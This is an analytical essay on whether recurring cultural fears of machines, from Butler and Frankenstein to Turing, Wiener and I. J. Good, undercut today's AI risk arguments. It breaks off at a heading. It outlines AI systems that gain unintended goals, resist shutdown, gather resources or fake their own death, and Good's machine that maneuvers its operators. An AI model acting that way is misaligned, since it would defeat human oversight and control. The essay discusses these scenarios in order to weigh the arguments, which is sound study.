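# Does the cultural recurrence of a fear count as evidence against AI risk arguments?

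## What is the argument from recurring fear, and who makes it?

The argument from recurrence is that AI risk is probably unreal or exaggerated because similar fears have appeared many times before. People told stories about artificial servants turning on their makers long before anyone could build a computer, and they have predicted ruin from many real inventions. Some commentators make this argument, usually in only a sentence or two, which makes it easy to agree with and rather hard to check.

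The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that the fear that technology we create "will rise up and destroy us" is "deeply coded into our culture". He traced this fear from the Greek myth of Prometheus through Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* to the *Terminator* films. He also listed AI with electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet as inventions that set off moral panics, which he described as social contagions that convince people a new technology will destroy the world, society, or both. He referred readers to Pessimists Archive, a project that documents the history of such scares. Fortune (2023) reported that later that month he compared worry about AI to "COVID hysteria".

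Andreessen granted that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that the "mere existence of a moral panic" does not mean "there is nothing to be concerned about". He objected that panic inflates a possibly legitimate concern until nobody can think about it clearly. Against the claim that AI might kill everyone, he made a different argument. He said that AI is mathematics and code and is not alive, so it has no goals and cannot want to harm anyone. Whether or not that argument is good, it does not depend on Prometheus, Shelley or past moral panics. How much those count as evidence on their own is a separate question.

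Three years later, people still regularly make the argument. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay by Philip Ball, describes what set off the latest round of debate. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and posted that it and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing the technology, said on British television on 9 September that this figure was "not unreasonable".

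The replies came quickly. On 17 September, George Pitcher (2026) described AI alarmism as a mixture of "eschatological hysteria and Luddism" in *AI alarmism is all too human*. Three days later, M. F. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, cited an Archbishop of York who told the English in 1014 that the world was nearing its end. In October, The Irish Times' column *AI apocalypse?* (2026) called doomsday "one of humanity's oldest catch cries". In November, Rikki Schlott (2026) called history "a helpful guide" in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*.

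The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, supported the argument with earlier examples of alarm. After the First World War a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau saw the world "moving ineluctably" towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. People then became alarmed about Japan, China and terrorism, and as those threats subsided, Mueller wrote, the alarmists "were left with AI". But he noted that Morgenthau made a flat prediction that proved wrong, whereas somebody who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance can claim to have been 90 per cent right if we are all still here in ten years. Mueller meant this as a jibe at cagey forecasters, and it is also a reason why nobody can score today's warnings as he scores Morgenthau's.

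Marie Boran's column *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026) lists earlier fears about technology. Newspapers of the 1940s called the first electronic computers a "controlled monster" that might soon be in control. "Grey goo" began in 1986 as a two-paragraph thought experiment by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler about self-copying machines that consume all living things. "Frankenfood" was an English professor's pun in a letter to a newspaper. Boran predicts that in three decades columnists will look back on a "Great AI Panic of the 2020s". But she concedes that the loudest alarms now come from "AI's own architects rather than outside moralists", which she calls new.

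### The argument on the other side

The AI risk argument is that AI systems more capable than people could pursue goals we did not intend and cause catastrophe or human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* popularized a version of it in 2014. In outline, (1) companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, and may well succeed. (2) Some of these systems will pursue goals over long periods, because a system that can complete a whole project is more valuable than one that answers questions. (3) Developers instil goals indirectly, through training, and cannot reliably check what goals a trained system has, so some systems will end up with goals nobody intended. (4) Having more resources and being hard to switch off help with almost any goal, so such a system would have a reason to escape human control. (5) If it were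 capable enough, people could not stop it. (6) Building such systems therefore carries a serious risk of catastrophe, including extinction.

None of these steps is about myths, films or how people felt about electric light. A critic can dispute a step, as Andreessen disputes (2) when he denies that AI has goals. Critics who rely on recurrence instead hold that arguments that look like this one have been wrong so often, or come from such a suspect source, that one can discount the conclusion without finding the mistake.

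That is a defensible view. Most people would delete a stranger's email promising to double their money in a month without first working out what was wrong with the scheme. Forecasters have terms for this kind of reasoning. Suppose a couple planning a new kitchen add up the stages of the job and expect it to take six weeks. They are taking the inside view, which means predicting from the details of the case itself. They then ask ten neighbours who have had the same work done and learn that eight of the jobs took more than three months. If they now expect a long job, they are taking the outside view, which means predicting from the record of similar cases. The neighbours' kitchens are their reference class, the set of past cases they group the new one with in order to predict it. The base rate is the share of cases in that class with a given outcome, here eight in ten for running past three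 months.

Finding similar cases is harder for AI than for kitchens. The couple know roughly which jobs are similar to theirs, and they asked all the neighbours, including the lucky ones. It is far from obvious whether warnings about AI should be compared with scares about household inventions, prophecies of the end of the world, or engineers' warnings about their own products. The share that proved right might be very different in each group.

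### Three versions

"We have heard this before" can mean several things, and people slide between them, sometimes inside a paragraph. The crudest version rests on a single example:

1. People once feared that coffee would do great harm.
2. It did not.
3. So AI, which people fear now, will not do great harm either.

A more interesting version concerns the origin of the fear:

1. The fear that our creations will turn on us comes from myth, or from some quirk of human psychology.
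2. A fear with that origin would be around whether or not the danger was real.
3. So the fear does not track danger, and we should not take it as a sign that AI is dangerous.

Andreessen's sentence about culture is an example of the origin version, as is much of *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, by James A. Lewis of the Washington think tank CSIS. Lewis attributes the worry to decades of films made under the threat of the nuclear bomb, a loss of faith that democratic societies can manage change, and an internet that rewards frightening stories. Ball blames the AI industry, which in his view has exploited a long history of tales about intelligent machines. These writers disagree about who is telling the story and why, but each explains the belief by something other than the evidence for it. Lewis openly rejects the charges before asking why people make them. "The question is not whether they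 are right, since they are not," he writes. Read strictly, the origin version does not support that claim. It shows at most that the fear is no evidence of danger, which is much weaker than showing that there is no danger.

The remaining version appeals to a track record:

1. Many people have warned that a new technology, or some other modern development, would bring catastrophe.
2. Nearly all of those warnings failed.
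3. The warning about AI is of the same kind.
4. So the warning about AI will probably fail too.

Lewis also makes this argument, in its boldest form. He calls the worry about AI the newest in "a series of panics, all of which have proven to be wrong", and lists the famine that a magazine predicted in 1964, the population bomb and peak oil. His own examples don't quite support the word "all". A few lines later he says that nuclear weapons did pose a real existential threat, and his list includes a pundit who warned in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. Covid-19 killed 7 million by Lewis's figure, so the pundit overestimated the toll, but a pandemic did occur. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), another think tank, generalized the record into a "tech panic cycle" whose fourth stage opens with the words "The tech apocalypse never arrives", which leaves no room for a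 warning that comes true.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) treats the argument much more carefully. It reviews a century of predicted ends, from bombing and fallout to overpopulation, resource exhaustion and now AI, and concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". But it grants at the outset that each prediction has its own reasoning, which should be judged apart from the trend. The essay also looks for popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation, and finds none in the early Industrial Revolution and almost none in the later nineteenth century, when trains and electric light were changing daily life. By its account, such fear took hold only after the First World War, when people had just seen industrial weapons at work. If that is right, the mass fear is about a century old and began as a response to real events. This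 weakens the appeal to Prometheus as evidence of a timeless human quirk, despite literary forerunners such as *Frankenstein* and the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler.

An opposite argument uses the same history. It holds that people have feared their own creations for centuries, that a fear that lasts so long must contain some wisdom, and that AI is therefore dangerous. Few people state it this directly. World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) comes close. It treats Shelley's novel as the start of a tradition that warns us about making beings that undo us, and asks whether we will heed the warnings, though it adds that these stories promise an "epic" future even more loudly. In *AI's Frankenstein Moment*, Joseph Luzzi (2026) makes the milder claim that the novel can help us understand and address AI, which a story can do without being evidence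 of anything. Andreessen himself moves toward the argument when he supposes that the myths evolved to make us take the risks of new technology seriously. Like the origin version, this argument is incomplete until someone shows that the age of a fear bears on whether the thing feared is real.

### The coffee example

The single-example version is common, even though it looks too weak to deserve a reply, and in 2024 Scott Alexander wrote an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten trying to work out why. He was responding to a social-media thread about old fears of coffee, where the reasoning was that people had worried about coffee and it turned out to be fine, so AI would be fine too. Alexander usually answers such arguments by pointing out that people have also worried about things that then happened, and asking how we know AI is not more like those. He reports that clever people seem surprised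 by this every time.

He shows the form of the inference with a parallel argument: someone once wrongly thought that halibut were not a kind of fish, therefore AI is a kind of fish. Nobody would accept this, and the coffee argument is no better, since both treat one person's mistake about one thing as evidence about an unrelated thing.

Alexander tries to rescue the coffee argument by considering what the speaker might mean. The speaker may mean that most technologies turn out all right, but the same people cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. Or they may mean that the world never ends, so people who predict doom have a very poor record. But most of the failed prophecies they cite were about many people dying, not everyone, and events that kill vast numbers of people do occur, such as the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. On the most charitable reading,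 coffee may be meant to remind people of marijuana, violent video games and all the other scares that came to little. The example is then shorthand for the track-record version, and its supporters must give a reason to think that groundless panics outnumber dangers that people ignored. Alexander lists ignored dangers too, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin. He thinks that showing which kind is more common lies "somewhere between 'nobody has done it' and 'impossible in principle'".

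Alexander's best point is about how the example was found. Suppose someone arguing that Russia will win its war with Ukraine mentions that Russia has good tanks. If a hundred things matter in a war and the speaker looked for one that favours Russia, we learn only that Russia is ahead on at least one of them, which we could have guessed. If he had picked one at random and it favoured Russia, we would have learned a little. Now imagine a hundred notable scares in history. Someone looking for a groundless one will find it whether ten of them were groundless or ninety, so his example doesn't help us tell which is true. If he had picked a scare at random, he would be nine times as likely to get a groundless one if ninety were groundless as if ten were. Even then, Alexander doubts that one random pick would count for much, because we have so much other evidence about which things are dangerous.

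The same objection applies to larger collections, because even a thousand clippings are a selected sample if someone gathered them to illustrate panic. Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, asked whether anyone has ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the Pessimists Archive.

Alexander finds the same flaw in an argument from his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI risk, likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Alexander had enjoyed this story as a lesson in humility for people who are sure that superintelligence is impossible. But a hostile listener could summarize it as "something was once possible, so superintelligent AI is possible too", which has the same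 flaw as the halibut example. A single case can refute someone who claims to be absolutely certain, but hardly anyone claims that. Nor does a single case always call for humility, since one person's lottery win gives other players no reason to be less confident that they will lose. Anyone who rejects the coffee argument must therefore also reject the Rutherford story, at least as evidence about AI.

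The thread claimed that kings and queens had seen coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution. They were right to, because, as Alexander points out in a footnote to the essay, people did organise in coffee houses before the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution, among others. We call the fear foolish mainly because we don't share the monarchs' reasons for fearing revolution. Anyone who wants to count failed warnings has to establish, case by case, exactly what people feared and whether it happened, since some fears that are now retold as foolish came true.

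The coffee example does not refute the origin version or the track-record version. The origin version depends on whether the source of a belief can discredit it when the belief also has arguments behind it. The track-record version needs an honest count of cases and a principle for deciding which ones to include. Both versions also assume that people who worry about AI now are worried about the same thing as the readers of *Frankenstein* were, which nobody has yet shown.

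## Is today's argument the same fear as Butler's or Frankenstein's?

"Machines turn on their makers" is a loose enough summary to fit almost every story and essay that people cite as a forerunner of AI risk. A better test is what causes the harm in each one. A creature that kills because its maker abandoned it is a different problem from a machine that follows a badly worded order, and you would prevent the two in different ways.

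### Butler's letter

The first person known to have argued at length that machines would take over was a sheep farmer. Samuel Butler left England for New Zealand in 1859 and read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, ran a letter from him over the signature "Cellarius". Butler, in *Darwin among the Machines*, argued roughly as follows:

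1. Machines improve far faster than animals or plants. They have gone from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, while living things have barely changed.
2. People keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which will do for them what intellect has done for us.
3. So we are building our own successors, and in the course of ages we will find ourselves the inferior race.
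4. Machines will then keep us as we keep horses and dogs. They will treat us kindly, because they need us to feed them, repair them and deliver their young.
5. Meanwhile we serve them more each day, and more people spend their lives tending them. Their supremacy is only a matter of time.
6. We should therefore destroy every machine at once. If we can't, that proves our servitude has already begun.

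Butler's call for "war to the death" is surprising, because he has just predicted that machines will treat us kindly. He even thinks we will probably be better off as domestic animals than in our "present wild state". His argument might still work if a comfortable life as a pet is a disaster, or if machines will be kind only as long as they need us. Butler gives the second possibility some support. He says that machines depend on us until they develop reproductive organs of their own, and that people will help them do so because it is in our interest. He notes that machines already make other machines, though he thinks mating between them is still a remote prospect.

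The machines in Butler's 1863 letter are nearly the opposite of hostile. They feel no jealousy, avarice or ambition, and they enjoy the contentment of "a spirit that knows no wants". Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* nevertheless tells readers that Butler foresaw "hostile creatures", and compares him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of the AI risk argument. In the letter, people lose their position because each improvement to a machine is beneficial, so nobody stops making improvements, and eventually nobody can. The closest worry today is about a gradual loss of control in which no machine ever rebels. The AI risk argument as usually stated is different because it requires machines that pursue goals, and Butler's have none.

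Two years later he changed sides. In *Lucubratio Ebria*, which he sent to The Press from London, Butler argued that machines are extra limbs. A monkey that learned to carry a stick had lengthened its arm, a pocket-book holds part of its owner's memory, and a railway train is a "seven-leagued foot which five hundred may own at once". He called it a mistake to "animalise" machines and expect their final triumph over mankind, and he blamed the mistake on "a previous correspondent of this paper", meaning himself. If machines are parts of us, they are not our rivals. His remaining concern, half in jest, was that the rich could afford many more limbs than the poor.

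Both views went into his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has got rid of its machines. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, identify a new idea in its chapters called "The Book of the Machines", which is that machines might live on us as parasites. An Erewhonian writer says machines "have preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". The writer argues that people spend huge amounts of labour on making machines breed better because they believe they profit from it. The writer also rejects the objection that machines cannot reproduce without our help, since some plants cannot reproduce without bees and we don't conclude that they have no reproductive system.

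The harm in this version comes from people's dependence on machines, which don't kill anyone. If machines make a weak man as effective as a strong one, weakness is no longer a disadvantage, and the human body might degenerate over generations. Butler, in *Erewhon*, imagines the body becoming "purely rudimentary", with the man "nothing but soul and mechanism".

### Was Butler joking?

Samuel Butler wrote to Darwin on 11 May 1872 that the takeover of machines was an "obviously absurd theory" he had first worked out "for mere fun". He had put it into *Erewhon* to show how easily a clever writer can make an absurd proposition look plausible. His target was *The Analogy of Religion*, a 1736 book in which the theologian Joseph Butler argued from likenesses between nature and scripture that God was the author of both. In the *Preface to Second Edition*, Samuel Butler described his machine chapters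 as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", without naming the book. He then promised Darwin a copy, assuring him in another letter that he had put himself straight about "having intended no villainy by the machines".

I would not take all of this at face value. Reviewers had accused Butler of ridiculing the theory of evolution, and he was writing to Darwin, so he had a strong motive to disown the argument about machines. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's longer history, treats the speeches in *Erewhon* as representative of Butler's own thinking because they grew out of his earlier essays. But those essays contradict each other. In his *Preface to the Revised Edition* of 1901, Butler recalled that the second essay, about limbs, had led him to a theory of heredity that he still believed to be "quite sound", though he made no such claim for the first.

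If Butler was joking, the most quoted early warning about machines should not be listed as an example of fear. A sceptic could add that the argument's inventor offered it as plausible nonsense. That would seriously weaken today's argument if it relied on Butler's analogy, which treats machines as a new kingdom of living things, with species, ancestors and offspring. But today's argument depends on claims about how developers train AI systems and what those systems then do, and these claims could be true even if the analogy is silly.

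### Frankenstein, the golem and R.U.R.

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein brings a being to life, recoils from it and runs away. The people it meets drive it off, and it takes revenge by killing people Victor loves. Its violence comes from resentment at being neglected, so the murders might not have happened if Victor had stayed and looked after it.

One passage comes much closer to today's concern. The creature asks for a companion, and Victor begins to make one. Then he thinks that the pair might have children, and that a "race of devils" might make the existence of humanity "precarious and full of terror". He destroys the unfinished companion, which leads the creature to further murders. Victor is abandoning a technology because of a risk to the whole species, half a century before *Erewhon*. But he fears a population of beings as vengeful as the first one, and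 columnists who invoke the novel rarely mean this scene.

The golem of Jewish legend is a man of clay whom a rabbi brings to life as a servant or protector. Versions differ, but in a well-known one from Prague, the golem runs wild after the rabbi forgets to deactivate it for the Sabbath. It has no grievance or plan. The harm comes from its master's carelessness, and he can usually stop the golem by removing the word that animates it.

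Prague also produced *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1920 play, which introduced the word "robot". According to the Czech Center's *Robots and Golems Oh My*, Čapek said in a 1935 interview that the robot was the "Golem in modern form". But his robots are much angrier than the golem. They are artificial people made of flesh rather than metal, and a company mass-produces them as cheap labour. They start out without feelings. Kinyon's *The Phenomenology of Robots* (1999) lists the pain nerves added by the manufacturers and the experiments that made the robots more irritable among the causes of their revolt. Radius, who leads the revolt, complains that robots make everything while humans "just command". Offered authority over other robots, he answers that he wants to be "lord of humans". The robots then kill everyone except one man.

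The robot uprising in Čapek's *R.U.R.* is a slave revolt, caused by resentment that the engineers made possible. Čapek summarized the play more broadly. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, quotes him as saying that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands", a description that also fits the golem or a runaway train. Jordan adds that the mechanical and chemical weapons of the First World War had appalled Čapek, so he had a recent, concrete example of invention gone wrong.

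Radius and Frankenstein's creature both hate people for how people treated them, so neither is much like the system in today's AI risk argument. The argument is that more resources and a secure power supply would help a system achieve almost any goal, so it would apply to a system that had never suffered and felt nothing towards us.

### The technical writers

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, gave two talks in 1951 about the future of thinking machines. His *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* questioned the commonplace that "you cannot make a machine to think for you". *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes the endings of both talks. In one, Turing reasoned that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, "in the way that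 is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". In the other, he considered switching off the power "at strategic moments", and thought that even if this worked, we should feel "greatly humbled" as a species.

In Turing's account, the harm comes from competition, and he says very little about how it would happen. Today's argument has several steps to explain why a more capable system would escape our control. Instead of giving such steps, Turing refers to Butler, whose machines had no wish to control anybody.

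Turing may not have been afraid either. Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, dismissed these endings as "comic-strip stuff". Another scholar, Diane Proudfoot, read them as "gentle mockery" of people who panic about AI, though with "a serious edge". Gonçalves thinks Turing was entirely serious about the machines and was satirizing intellectuals who feared losing their status. On this reading, Turing looked forward to machines that would humble such people and spread power more widely.

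In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described checkers programs that learned to beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He thought this refuted the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in. He worried that, because machines work so fast, we might understand what one is doing only after it has finished, when it is too late to switch it off.

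Wiener's examples of harm involve no ill will. A factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner by making bottles that no one would buy. If the rules of a war game did not match what we wanted, a machine that learned to fight wars by playing it might win on points while losing everything its country cared about, perhaps even the country itself. Wiener compared this to stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death.

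Wiener also discussed Butler, and thought machines had changed in an important way since Butler's time. The old ones "involved only power, not a certain degree of thinking and communication", so the public could not apply its old assumptions to the new ones. This is an early reply to people who treat each warning about machines as a repeat of the last, although Wiener gave it in order to take Butler's prediction more seriously. He thought Butler's catastrophe came nearer as machines improved, because we want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible. A clever Greek slave in Rome, for example, could end up running his master's affairs without a revolt.

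*AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline by lukeprog (2012) on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes a 1959 article by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. Good argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, which would set off an "explosion". The result might be utopia or "the extermination of the human race", so the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1965 he named this process the "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

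By 1970 Good had also considered the off switch, and he was less confident than Turing that it would work. The machine could recommend older men with no worries about losing their jobs as its operators, then replace them with robots, and then have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks". Good concluded that we must keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", as we should with politicians.

The table compares each case with the main steps of today's argument.

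| Case | Cause of the harm | More capable than people? | Goals its makers did not intend? | Resists control because that helps with almost any goal? | Can people stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* (1818) | Neglect, then resentment | Stronger, not much cleverer | Yes, revenge | No | Perhaps not, if it had children |
| Golem legend | A careless master | Stronger only | No real goals | No | Usually |
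| Butler's letter (1863) | Competition and dependence | Eventually | No, it wants nothing | No | Only by destroying all machines, perhaps too late |
| *Erewhon* (1872) | Dependence | Eventually | No | No | Yes, by giving up machines |
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | Resentment | At most work | Yes, mastery | No | No |
| Turing (1951) | Competition | Yes | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not in the long run |
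| Wiener (1960) | A goal carried out too literally | Faster, and better at some tasks | Yes | No | Perhaps not in time |
| Good (1959–1970) | Wrong goals after runaway improvement | Yes | Yes, unless we take care | In part, since it guards its power supply | Probably not |
| Today's argument | Goals nobody intended | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if it is capable enough |

The closest matches to today's argument come from people who knew how computers worked. Even I. J. Good did not quite state the general point that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The earliest example of this idea on lukeprog's timeline is Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, in which a program that spreads between computers learns to protect itself, acquires resources and fakes its own death. Today's argument is therefore much younger than *Frankenstein*,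 although some of its parts are old.

### Who had read whom?

A person who repeats a warning adds less evidence than one who reaches it independently, so it matters how these writers got their ideas. Taylor and Dorin describe the history as a "conversation" that has lasted more than 150 years. If they are right, many of the later writers knew of the earlier warnings.

Butler was not the only one to start from Darwin. In 1860 the botanist Asa Gray explained natural selection by asking readers to imagine that boats could breed. In about 1867 the young Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described to a Cambridge discussion club a machine whose wheels and bands would let it learn by association. He said it might build others like itself, which natural selection would then improve. Marshall drew on Herbert Spencer's evolutionary writings and Charles Babbage's calculating machines, and nothing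 in Taylor and Dorin's account connects him to Butler. His paper stayed unpublished until 1994, so it can hardly have influenced many people outside the club. This is the best case of independent discovery in this history, but Marshall wasn't frightened by the idea, and thought such machines might evolve sympathy and moral character.

It is less clear whether the novelist George Eliot took the idea from Butler. The narrator of her 1879 chapter "Shadows of the Coming Race" imagines unconscious machines that repair and reproduce themselves and finally replace us. Asked where these ideas came from, the narrator says they seem to be "flying around in the air with other germs". Butler believed that Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin think she could have reached the idea without him, since she had read *On the Origin of Species* within days of its publication and knew both Darwin and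 Spencer. But they also think she may have been alluding to Butler on purpose.

When Butler's *Erewhon* first appeared, anonymously, many readers took it for a sequel to *The Coming Race*, an 1871 novel by Edward Bulwer-Lytton. Butler protested that he had nearly finished his book before he saw even an advertisement for Bulwer-Lytton's, and that the many small similarities between them had surprised him. Writers who have read the same scientists can produce similar books without copying each other.

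Butler's influence is easier to trace in the twentieth century. E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence on his work. In his story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in the care of a vast machine and die because it breaks down, not because it rebels. Turing cited *Erewhon*, Wiener referred to Butler by name, and Good knew Turing. In *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, another chapter of their history, Taylor and Dorin also see Butler's influence in American magazine fiction, such as S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929), in which self-designing machines replace humanity. Similarity is weaker evidence of influence than an acknowledgement, since Wright could have extrapolated from the machines around him just as Butler did.

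Shelley wrote four decades before Darwin published the theory Butler drew on, so she took nothing from Butler. Čapek said he had the golem in mind. Wiener's idea of a machine that follows instructions literally came partly from old tales about magic and partly from existing programs. In a passage from his last book, *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), reproduced by Brain Pickings, he warns that if we hand decisions to "an inexorable magic or an inexorable machine", we must ask the right questions in advance. Jack Williamson had already written a version of this as fiction in 1947. In "With Folded Hands", robots ordered to protect people from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists.

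Today's argument is linked to the earlier ones partly through the Extropians email list, which began in 1991. According to lukeprog, its members worked out many ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later published. Fineman (1999) posted one of the machine chapters from *Erewhon* to the list as *The Book of the Machines (Butler)*. Some members could therefore read Butler there, but this doesn't show that they got their arguments from him. Later readers on LessWrong were surprised by how early the ideas had appeared. One, in *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, was "struck by the strong overlap" with the site's own discussions, and the person who posted *The Book of Machines* there found it "incredible" that Butler had written so early. Readers this surprised probably did not take the idea directly from Wiener or Butler, though they may well have got it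 from someone who did.

### Does the fear vary between cultures?

If the fear of artificial beings were a fixed part of human nature, we would expect to find it nearly everywhere, but the evidence so far comes disproportionately from a few places. Taylor and Dorin acknowledge that they searched mainly in English, and that the works they review, mostly by young white men, may lean towards dystopia. They do include Čapek's Czech play and a 1958 Soviet story by Anatoly Dneprov, in which small self-copying robots, released on an island to evolve into better weapons, eventually kill their inventor. These two works show that the fear is not limited to English speakers, but not that it is universal.

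Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted the material into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will give them longer lives, but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for freedom from work and fear becoming obsolete. They hope machines will satisfy their desires and fear growing alienated from each other. Only the last pair, the hope of power over others and the fear of an uprising, concerns machines that turn on us. Their 2023 collection of studies, *Imagining AI*, extends the subject to countries including Japan, China and Russia.

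Japan is the usual counterexample to the claim that everyone fears robots. Astro Boy, a robot child who protects people, has been one of its best-loved fictional characters since the 1950s. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Western fiction also has many lovable robots and one hero cannot represent a country. But if the balance of hope and fear does differ between cultures, neither a universal human bias nor a universal human insight is enough to explain the fear.

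### How many fears are there?

I count three fears in these works, though one could divide them more finely. The first is of a wronged creature that hates us for what we did to it, as in *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* The second is of a successor that displaces us because it is better at things and we have come to rely on it, as in Butler, Eliot and Turing. The third is of a literal-minded servant that ruins us by doing what we asked, as in Wiener's bottle factory. The golem story fits none of these neatly, but it is closest to the third.

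The AI risk argument combines the fear of the servant with the fear of the successor, and adds a reason why a system with almost any goal would resist control. It takes almost nothing from the fear of the wronged creature. It leaves out the hatred and revenge in *Frankenstein*, which is a problem for anyone who traces the argument back to that story.

There are also few separate sources: Shelley, the golem legend, Darwin's early readers, and the tales of literal-minded magic. The people who worked on computers might count as a fifth, since they had new evidence from machines that learned, but several of them had also read Butler. Five is far fewer than a list of every robot story since 1818 would suggest, and anyone who treats the long tradition as many independent warnings of the danger has to accept the smaller number too.

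A sceptic can reply that these differences don't matter. If people keep reaching the same conclusion for new reasons, perhaps they start with the conclusion and find the reasons afterwards. I think this objection has some force against the line from Butler through Turing to Good, who all expect machines to end up in charge but explain it differently. It is much weaker against the collection as a whole, because the conclusions differ too. Butler's humans live as contented pets, Forster's die when their machine fails, and Shelley's creature murders a handful of people.

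These texts also don't supply the string of failed predictions that the track-record version needs. Shelley and Čapek were not forecasting anything. Butler, if he meant it, wrote of "the course of ages". Turing thought that if machines did overtake us, it would almost certainly happen within a thousand years, a period that ends in 2951.

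## Does explaining where a fear comes from show that it is unfounded?

The origin version of the argument from recurrence depends on a psychological account of why people would fear their own machines even if the machines were harmless, not on a long list of failed predictions. Andreessen says little more than that the fear is coded into our culture. Psychologists have given much better accounts, and some of their evidence is solid.

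### Why frightening claims do well

People believe a claim more readily when it describes a danger. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) tested this in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*. They worded each of ten facts in two ways, one stressing a hazard and the other a benefit. For example, one version might say that 5 per cent of heart attacks kill, and the other that 95 per cent do not. They told 202 American volunteers that the statements came from the news, and showed each volunteer only one version of each fact. On a scale from 1 ("not at all true") to 7 ("totally true"), the volunteers rated the hazard versions 4.74 on average and the benefit versions 4.34. A repeat with 977 people gave averages of 4.59 and 4.16.

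That is less than half a point, but a small preference can add up when a story passes through thousands of people. To look for the accumulated effect, Fessler and colleagues had students who didn't know the hypothesis read 220 popular urban legends and mark whether each described a hazard, a benefit, both or neither. Hazards came up about three times as often as benefits in the legends, and about one and a half times as often in 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures. The researchers expected the imbalance to be greatest for the beliefs that are hardest to check. Predictions about machines that nobody has built yet are not much easier to check than beliefs about ghosts, so they may be prone to the same imbalance.

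Neither result shows that frightening claims are usually false. The ten statements were facts, so the volunteers were closer to the truth when they read the hazard versions. The urban legends were all untrue because the researchers defined an urban legend as an untrue story. Even if most of them were frightening, a sample with no true stories can't show what share of frightening stories are false.

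People also think better of someone who warns of a danger. Boyer and Parren (2015), in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, gave participants pairs of near-identical descriptions of a trek in the Amazon, a computer program and a recipe for wildebeest stew. In each pair, one writer mentioned a danger and the other replaced it with something harmless. For the trek, one warned of leeches that leave deep burns, while the other mentioned colourful birds. Of 111 participants, 73 per cent thought the writer who mentioned leeches was more competent, and 22 per cent chose the other writer. Most participants also chose the writer who gave a warning for the program (69 per cent) and the stew (56 per cent).

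When Boyer and Parren replaced the birds with a remark about the region's poverty, which is bad news but no threat to a hiker, most participants still chose the warning about leeches. So the tendency of gloomy people to sound clever doesn't fully explain the preference. In another study, participants found writers who gave warnings more competent but less pleasant.

This may help to explain why a researcher who says that AI could kill everyone gets invited onto television. But the effect depended on people comparing descriptions. When they had read only one, they rated it about equally useful with or without a threat (5.4 and 5.5 out of 7). The threats were also trivial, such as a stew that turns bitter if it simmers too long, and all the participants were Americans recruited online. The participants' judgment may also have been reasonable, since someone who knows about the leeches knows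 something useful about the trek.

Boyer and Parren add a speculation that seems more important for AI. They suggest that people tend not to test warnings, so someone who gives a false one can keep a good reputation. If a neighbour tells you that a berry is poisonous, you will probably never eat one to find out.

### An alarm that is usually wrong

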